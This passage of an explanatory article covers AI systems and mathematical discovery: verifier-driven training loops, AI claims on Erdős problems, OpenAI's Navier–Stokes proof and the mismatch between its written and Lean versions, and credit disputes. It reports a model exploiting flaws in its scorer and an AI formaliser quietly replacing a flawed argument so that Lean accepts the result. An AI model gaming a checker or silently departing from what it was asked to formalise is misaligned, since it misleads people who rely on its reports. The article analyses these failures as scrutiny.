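where ρ = 1/(1 + λ), γ = η/(1 + λ), and Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number η sets how strongly the archive influences the model, and λ sets how strongly the base distribution pulls it back.

Without that pull, λ is 0 and the rule multiplies each output's probability by exp(η sₜ(x)) before rescaling. Suppose two truths each have a probability of one in 1,000, and the model happens to generate the first one, which enters the archive. Outputs in the archive score 1, all others score 0, and η is set so that each round doubles the weight of archived outputs before rescaling. If nothing else enters the archive, the first truth makes up about half of all output after 10 rounds and 99.9% after 20. By then the second truth's probability has fallen below one in a million.

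With 100 outputs per round, the model has about a 39% chance of never finding the second truth, however long the loop runs. Avestimehr and colleagues call this lock-in. The verifier has made no mistake, and the second truth is no harder to find than the first was, but the first came up earlier.

### Anchoring to a base distribution

When λ is above 0, the base distribution limits how far the model can drift. If the model starts at the base distribution and scores differ by at most L, then in every round

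e^(−C) × B(x) ≤ Qₜ(x) ≤ e^C × B(x), with C = ηL/λ

With λ = 1 in the example above, no output can fall below half its base probability. The second truth therefore keeps a probability of at least one in 2,000, and the chance that it appears at least once in 100 rounds of 100 outputs is more than 99%.

The same limit also restricts learning, because no output can rise above twice its base probability. With λ = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 1,024 in either direction, so the model can learn much more, but rare true answers can also become much less likely.

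Yue and colleagues tried a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is a form of anchoring. It left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, the opposite of what one might hope. The penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. In NOVA's terms, the limit would be roughly e^1000, which is too large to guarantee anything, so the experiment doesn't contradict the theorem. It shows that such weak anchoring can't be relied on to preserve rare answers.

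Anchoring keeps every output the base model can produce, but it can't add new ones. The update rule multiplies by a power of B(x), so an output with a base probability of 0 stays at 0. In the example with λ = 1, an output with a base probability of one in a trillion keeps at least half of that probability, which is still too low for sampling to find it in practice. To reach such outputs, the system needs another source of candidates, such as a mathematician's hint or a search that combines partial solutions.

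### The rising cost of discoveries

Even a loop that keeps exploring finds new truths more and more slowly. Suppose we rank the truths by how often the model produces them, and the one at rank j has a probability proportional to 1/j^α, with α above 1. After S accepted true outputs, counting repeats, the model has typically found the truths that it would produce at least once in S tries. Those are roughly the first S^(1/α) in the ranking. Turning this around, the cost of finding D different truths is on the order of

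D^α

Making ten times as many discoveries takes about 100 times as much compute if α is 2, and about 32 times as much if α is 1.5. More and more of that compute goes to truths the model has already found.

This law depends on the ranking having this shape and on true outputs remaining a steady share of everything the model generates, and Avestimehr and colleagues stress that it isn't universal. It also covers only the resources needed to generate candidates. Testing them in a laboratory could take far more.

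### How errors fill the archive

As new truths become rarer, errors also make up a larger share of the outputs the verifier accepts. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a new truth, the rest are errors, and the verifier accepts 90% of truths and 1% of errors. Out of a million outputs, it accepts 900 of the 1,000 truths and 9,990 of the 999,000 errors, so only about 8% of the accepted outputs are true.

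The position gets worse as the loop uses up the easy discoveries:

| New truths among outputs | True share of accepted outputs | False-positive rate needed for a 90% true share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.001% |

For every tenfold drop in the share of new truths, the verifier must become about ten times as strict. Retraining can make accepted errors permanent, because the update rule reinforces them just as it does accepted truths. Anchoring limits how common an error can become but doesn't remove it from the archive.

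A second check would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. It would leave 810 truths and about 100 errors, so 89% of the accepted outputs would be true. Repeating the first check would not help if it failed on the same outputs both times. Developers may not notice the problem, because it is hard to measure how rare new truths have become. The Good–Turing estimate, which counts monofacts in the training data, can indicate how much of the model's output is absent from that data, but not how much of that output is true.

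### Where real systems depart from the model

NOVA guarantees that the loop will eventually find every truth in a finite domain if it keeps all its discoveries, continues to give each undiscovered truth a chance, accepts truths often enough and never accepts an error. Lean meets the last condition for formal proofs, but software tests, laboratory measurements and language-model judges generally don't. Their false-positive rate may also rise during training, because a model rewarded for exploiting a flaw in the scorer will learn to exploit it more often.

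Many real systems also train without a penalty for drifting from the original model. Yue and colleagues left this penalty out of their main comparison of training algorithms, following two well-known earlier systems. Even if a computer archive saves every discovery, the model can still lose the ability to produce one of them.

Under the update rule in the lock-in example, finding one truth did not help find the other. A neural network that learns one proof, however, may get better at similar proofs, as Sun and colleagues' model did when it combined skills it had learned separately. NOVA can represent this by giving higher scores to outputs that resemble the archive, so lock-in is mainly a risk for truths that look unlike anything found so far.

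The guarantee also sets no time limit. NOVA represents knowledge as a set of separate items that a model can draw one at a time, and Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out much of how science advances, including new measurements and new ways of framing a problem.

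## Erdős problems: solved by a model or found in old papers?

Developers can easily check whether a model's output is already in their own archive, but checking the mathematical literature is much harder. The best-documented cases of this difficulty involve the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions across papers and letters before his death in 1996.

In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects Erdős problems and tracks which ones have solutions. On 17 October 2026, its database listed 1,221 problems, 576 of them as resolved, according to Willems in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. The rest are labelled "open", but Bloom warns that this reflects only his current belief and that there may be literature he doesn't know of. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) treats the label as a rough sign that at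 least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. The label doesn't mean that anyone has tried hard to solve the problem.

### The claim of October 2025

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem that looked too approachable to be open, and it pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then looked for more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke announced GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

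Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the ten problems, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom as saying he "personally was unaware of" them. Weil had described the problems as unsolved, but they were only listed as open, and a problem listed as open may already have a solution. Weil deleted the post.

The search was still useful, because forgotten solutions can be very hard to find. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known they had solved an Erdős problem. An example that Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves the conjecture in problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. A keyword search would probably miss such passages, just as it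 could miss the insurer's entry about the "Harker premises".

A forgotten solution is also an unusually easy kind of minority view to verify. One paper contains it and everyone else treats the question as open, but a mathematician can read the proof instead of counting sources or judging their reliability. The reference still has to exist. In a later project, a model cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that Feng and colleagues couldn't find. They found a similar theorem, with different exponents, in a 1998 paper.

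### Problem 124 and the missing condition

In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the company Harmonic, gave the company's system Aristotle problem 124, which the site listed as open. Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, produced a formal proof within hours.

The problem starts with several different whole numbers of at least 3, for example 3, 4 and 5, and takes all their powers:

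- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 5, 25, 125, …

It asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of these powers, using each entry in the lists at most once. For instance, 11 is 5 + 4 + 1 + 1. The fractions 1/(d − 1) for the starting numbers d must add up to at least 1. Here the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12.

With the 1s included, the proof is short. For any power x in the lists, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so the smaller powers across all the lists add up to at least x − 1. If these smaller powers can already make every total up to their sum, adding x extends that range without leaving a gap. Starting from the 1s and repeating this step reaches every whole number. Mathematicians call the general principle Brown's criterion.

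In a 1996 paper, Erdős and others had asked a harder version of the question that excludes the 1s. This argument can't start there, because no sum equals 1 or 2. If all the starting numbers are multiples of 3, every sum is too, and the answer is no. The harder version therefore also requires that the starting numbers have no common factor. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from Brown's criterion, and that nobody had noticed until Alexeev tried Aristotle.

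Lean had checked the proof correctly, but the theorem was apparently not the one Erdős had intended. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the formal statement. By January 2026, the problem page listed two questions and marked only the easier one as solved.

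### How else a statement can miss the question

A formal statement can differ from the intended question even when it was copied accurately from its source. Bloom's site accurately transcribed problem 75, which concerns infinite graphs, from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper and stated it correctly in two others. Feng and colleagues learned this only after a model had solved the flawed version and they had consulted outside experts.

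Ambiguous terms also cause trouble. Problem 741 refers only to "density", which has three reasonable readings. The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it, as N grows. Because that share may never settle on one value, mathematicians also define an upper density, the highest level to which it keeps returning, and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a Google DeepMind system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the question for lower density is still open.

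This can considerably change the number of successes a company reports. DeepMind announced in May 2026 that the same system had resolved 9 of 353 open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously resolved four.

### Four apparently new answers from 700 problems

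Feng and colleagues give the clearest picture of how many candidate solutions are new. In December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical text and used a model to check them. Human mathematicians then reviewed the answers that passed.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
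| Answers the checking model considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers people could clearly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

About two thirds of the graded answers were fundamentally flawed, so the checking model had a serious false-positive problem. Lean, a proof checker, would have caught those errors. It could also have settled a disagreement about problem 1051, where four mathematicians accepted the first proof and a fifth found one step too loosely justified. But it would not have ruled out the 50 other answers that people rejected, which correctly solved misread or misstated questions.

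Nine of the 13 remaining solutions were already in the literature. In five cases, Aletheia had pointed to the published solution. In the other four, it seemed to have worked out the answer itself, and the researchers found the earlier solution afterwards. They had read its reasoning logs to check that it hadn't copied a paper, but they couldn't rule out that it had learned the solution in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

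The researchers' own experts judged that none of the four new results would justify a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. Feng and colleagues think these problems were open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They consider problem 1051, on whether certain infinite sums are irrational, a possible exception.

### From obscure problems to famous ones

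Other claims of novelty from around that time had mixed results. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who worked with his friend Liam Price, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that another user found the solution within hours in a 1977 paper by Erdős. In January, the pair obtained a proof of problem 728. Nobody has found an earlier solution to that problem, though Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

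Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of Problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. An earlier solution then turned up. It used a different argument, so the model's proof appears to be new even though the theorem was already known.

The case for novelty is much stronger for the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about the answer using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof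 to one of the field's top journals without hesitation.

A forgotten solution is unlikely here, because many mathematicians had worked on the problem and published partial results. Most of them also believed the conjecture, so the model's conclusion contradicted the prevailing expert opinion. This is good evidence that a model can reach a correct minority answer despite a consensus against it in the training text, at least when a proof can decide the matter. It is unclear how often this happens, because OpenAI disclosed little about its attempts.

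### FrontierMath Erdős

To measure that, the research organisation Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult open problems. He selected 68 conjectures in August 2026, requiring that each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, in a single attempt that costs at most $300 and takes at most 72 hours. It has no internet access but can read 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

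A separate program checks that the submitted theorem is identical to Epoch's statement, so a model can't substitute an easier one. Epoch's own statements could still be wrong, as *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) acknowledges. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an existing DeepMind collection, and AI formalised the other 18, which Bloom then reviewed.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money, and its total rose to five:

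| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (fixed-budget run) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (fixed-budget run) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts, including 172 failed ones on 56 other conjectures, cost more than $220,000 in total. The Lean requirement probably lowers the scores, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. OpenAI's unit distance proof took 18 pages as ordinary text but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

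Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property. Dividing the largest member of a set of n numbers by 2ⁿ gives 8/16 = 0.5 for the first set and 7/16 ≈ 0.44 for the second. Mathematicians had lowered this ratio to 0.22002 with larger sets. Erdős conjectured that it can't fall below some fixed positive number, but Astra proved that it can get as close to zero as one likes.

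These five results appear to be new to the world. The problems are well studied, and nobody knew of a solution in August 2026, after the training data of all the tested models ended. Astra also produced three different arguments across its six disproofs of problem 74, and three across its four proofs of problem 126, which makes it less likely that it was recalling one forgotten paper. But Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a new theorem may need no significant new idea. They add that experts have not yet worked out how the proof of problem 571, which they consider the hardest of the five, relates to the substantial earlier work on it.

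Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many of these came from more than 700 manuscripts that OpenAI released that month, written by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof.

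### What a novelty check needs

Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't show that the theorem is new, because Lean accepts proofs of old theorems too. Searching Lean's library wouldn't show this either, since the library contains only a tiny share of published mathematics.

A sound check should first establish exactly what the question asks by comparing it with every paper in which its author posed it. The literature search should continue after the solution is known, because the solution suggests other places to look. A more general theorem may already imply the result, or the result may have appeared outside research journals. After Aletheia and GPT-5.2 Pro had found the same counterexample to problem 397, the problem turned out to be a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists should also compare the proof with earlier arguments,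 and the developers should disclose the model's logs and the cutoff date of its training data.

After an unsuccessful search for earlier solutions, the probability that a solution is new depends on the problem. Suppose a search finds an existing solution 80% of the time. In the study by Feng and colleagues, at most 4 of the 13 solutions were new, so the odds of novelty for a similar problem start at about 4 to 9. If the search finds nothing, they rise fivefold to about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. A second unsuccessful search would raise this to 92% if its chance of missing a paper were independent of the first's, but two searches with the same keywords or the same model may well miss the same paper. For a famous problem with starting odds of 99 to 1, one unsuccessful search raises the probability to 99.8%.

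Any claim that a solution is new should also remain open to correction. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, then reduced the count to four because of what was found in the literature, not because of mathematical errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a later survey, still credits them with five. Feng and colleagues found checking the literature the slowest part of the project, though only 27 candidates had reached their experts. By comparison, OpenAI's October release contains 372 families of results.

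## The Navier–Stokes proof and its check in Lean

A month before it released those manuscripts, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each since 2000. So many specialists had worked on it that a forgotten solution is very unlikely. OpenAI published a 166-page proof in English and a Lean version that passed Lean's check. But the two versions contain different arguments, so the check doesn't cover everything in the English proof.

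### The problem and the claim

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any external force. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, keeps the fluid from being compressed. The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth, without jumps or kinks, always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a speed v starts at 1 and always grows at the rate v², then v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against such growth.

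Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution:

| Statement | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | Repeating in every direction | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Smooth | Some flow breaks down |
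| D | Repeating in every direction | Smooth | Some flow breaks down |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner, longer and faster. The total energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, if the speed there doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the region's kinetic energy halves.

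It is easy to write down a flow that becomes infinitely fast and then use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. Usually that force becomes infinite too, which the problem doesn't allow. The hard part is to design a flow in which the equation's other terms become huge but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

C and D explicitly allow a smooth force, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Fefferman as saying he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* nevertheless treats the force as a possible weakness and reads OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt.

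A singularity without any force would be a stronger result, but OpenAI's proof leaves open whether one can form. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed such a result in a 79-page paper on 20 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, and that nobody outside the team had reported checking the formal statement.

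### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI says the work began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They gave all the open Millennium problems to groups of agents. Each agent was a copy of the new model that could run code, read a cached copy of the internet and message others in its group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove smoothness (statements A and B) while others tried to disprove it (statements C and D).

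The researchers redirected the effort several times. They had also given the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by showing that such a fluid can develop a singularity with no external force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution in their prompts. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had received such guidance.

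That group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then took 17 hours to write the Lean version and get it accepted. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the Navier–Stokes work cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. Willison puts the cost of the attempts on all the problems at $15 million.

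The theorem was new, but the general strategy wasn't. Quanta Magazine traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who build a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow. By 2023, they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, so the method did not solve the prize problem. The agents could probably read the two mathematicians' papers in the cached copy of the internet, but the literature had no way to keep the combined force smooth.

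The conclusion had also become less of a minority view. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity. A series of results on the Euler equations, starting in 2013, had since changed many experts' minds.

### What Lean's acceptance establishes

NPR reports that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians therefore generally agree the result is correct. Lean's acceptance establishes the theorem as stated in the code, so people can rely on it without following the proof, but someone still has to read three other things.

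The first is the formal statement. If it left out the condition that the force must be smooth, the theorem would be easy to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof. A similar omission led an AI system to solve the easier version of Erdős problem 124.

The definitions behind the statement matter just as much. Statement C implies that for some force and starting state, no smooth solution exists for all time. This claim would be trivially true if the formal definition of a solution included an impossible condition by mistake. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example of how a definition can go wrong. Let n be the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the sum of two whole numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because every n equals n + 0. But the function in Lean's library that finds the smallest member of a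 set returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, even though the original wording defines no such r.

Finally, an author can add an unproved claim as an axiom, or fill a gap with the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept the step without proof. These are the easiest problems to find, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

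Outside experts checked the statement of a later claimed result before OpenAI released the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared the Lean formalisation with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They also said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI still hadn't released.

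### Where the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean code and found that the two don't match. Their first example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation Nφ = F in two variables, where N is the derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the size of φ and its derivatives in terms of the size of F and its derivatives. The written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of F to bound m derivatives of φ. The corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker.

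The numbers come from splitting F into waves of different frequencies. If s derivatives of F are bounded, a wave with frequency k has a size of at most about 1/k^s. Solving for φ can multiply that by k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by k^m. With s = m + 4, this leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so their combined size is about k × 1/k³ = 1/k², which has a finite sum over all frequencies. With only m + 3 derivatives, the combined size would be about 1/k, and the sum would be infinite.

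By this calculation, the written lemma looks correct, but Lean hasn't checked it. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs. The extra derivative matters little here, because F has derivatives of every order.

The other example comes from the part of the proof that rules out a second solution for the same force and starting state. Without that step, a smooth solution might exist alongside the singular one, and statement C would not follow. At one point, the written proof bounds a quantity using only the size of the difference between the two supposed solutions. The bound in Lean also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space. The written proof also relies on a published theorem that the Lean proof avoids.

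Bastounis and colleagues object to treating Lean's acceptance of the code as a check of the written argument. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

They explain the mismatch by how a model produces a formal proof. It uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts the code. Nothing in that loop tests whether the code still follows the original reasoning, and if the original contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed. In a small test, they gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. They asked for this argument in Lean, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation,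 (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the original argument was sound.

OpenAI has responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen, too, thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI's response is plausible, but if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one. Mathematicians are trying to learn from the other, which people will have to check in the usual way.

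Finding such mismatches may be fairly quick. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare Lemma 8.6 with the code, it described the discrepancy in under four minutes. They had already told it which lemma worried them, and they stress that confirming the examples by hand took a long time. Still, OpenAI could have made the same kind of comparison for every lemma and published a list of the differences.

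### Undecidability and a single proof

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can guarantee faithful translation in general. Their argument extends the example of the nonexistent number n, defined as the smallest number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in whole numbers. The same definition can be written with any other polynomial equation. They argue that a faithful translator must know whether the text defines a number, since if it doesn't, there is nothing to translate.

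No program can answer that question correctly for every polynomial with nine or more unknowns besides n. The proof builds on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which was to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. The question would remain undecidable even with a perfect source of answers to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Bastounis and colleagues obtain harder and harder questions, without limit, by adding further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition.

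This has little bearing on any single proof. The theorem shows that no single program can give the right answer for every text in an infinite family. A program or a person can still translate a particular text correctly, just as programmers can prove that a particular program stops although the halting problem is undecidable. The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", or to one that translates the claim conditionally, as "if such an n exists, then …". Bastounis and colleagues might reply that the conditional version changes the meaning. Either way, the differences they found in OpenAI's proof, such as five derivatives instead of four, have nothing to do with undecidable definitions.

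Their practical evidence is more worrying. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Its paper reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. A member of the Lean community who looked through the formalised statements couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AI models to check that the translations were faithful.

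The textbook project is a harder test than a famous problem because every definition and theorem must be right, and an error in one can spread to the rest. To learn whether Navier–Stokes flows can break down, a reader needs to check only one statement and its definitions. Checking will also get harder as formal proofs grow; Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines.

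### The dispute over credit and training data

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had been working on singularities in fluids with several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a proof in Lean that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They announced it on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, and that those who knew could include OpenAI's agents as well as its people. He also said OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

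OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also points out that the proofs differ considerably and that only the pair's Euler result needs a force. It acknowledges that the pair were first with the forced version, and says it contacted them on 6 September to offer a simultaneous release.

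Both teams relied heavily on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which could innocently explain why their approaches are similar. But outsiders can't test that explanation, because they can't inspect the training data. As The Next Web notes, formalisation can't show where an idea came from. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether scientists can safely use such companies' tools for unpublished work.

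The answer affects how much of the method was new to the model, but the theorem was new to the world either way. Alpöge and Buckmaster had not proved it, but they believed they had a proof of a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

Some of OpenAI's earlier results also raised doubts about credit, which Lean can't check. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in a paper of nearly 250 pages by GPT-6 Astra used ideas from recent literature without citing them properly. OpenAI had originally said that nobody had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade.

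### The Jacobian counterexample

A July 2026 result on the Jacobian conjecture was much easier to check. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that move each point to another by polynomial formulas. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, is the factor by which the map stretches areas or volumes near each point. In this example, it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

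A single map that meets the condition but has no such inverse disproves the conjecture. Alpöge found one in three dimensions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and posted it on X, crediting the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026). Checking such a map takes only routine algebra. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof checker separate from Lean.

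This result is the most firmly established of those discussed here, because the counterexample is small enough for anyone with the right training to check directly. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a conjecture as something mathematicians believe to be true but have not proved. If most mathematicians believed this one, the counterexample showed that the majority was wrong.

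The discovery did not immediately change the models' answers. About two days later, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample and the problem was still open. The conjecture had been described as open for decades, and Claude's training text presumably predated the discovery. A search could have corrected the answer.

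### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October made the problem of checking much larger. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of work with ChatGPT Pro. It also quotes a company representative as saying that OpenAI had published about half of the results without fully verifying them.

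OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. OpenAI says it found the mistake in an internal audit. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have started by releasing the results that had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That would have been a sensible order, since withdrawals in the first days make people doubt the sound results too.

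Infobae also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been verified in Lean. This is a small sample from one field, but it suggests that many of the results are correct or nearly correct answers to questions few people were asking. Another mathematician was overwhelmed by the list of abstracts alone, which ran to about 40 pages.

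Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is a rate of 0.4%, but this is a minimum because specialists have examined only a fraction of them. The results with Lean proofs are very probably true as stated in the code, but people still need to check the statements and look for earlier solutions. Results without Lean proofs still need ordinary peer review. OpenAI has promised corrections, more formal proofs and money for workshops.

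### Correct proofs that few people understand

Many mathematicians complain more about how little they have learned from the Navier–Stokes proof than about errors. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. On 11 September, Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a statement. They argued that solving problems is only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight", and warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers could do harm.

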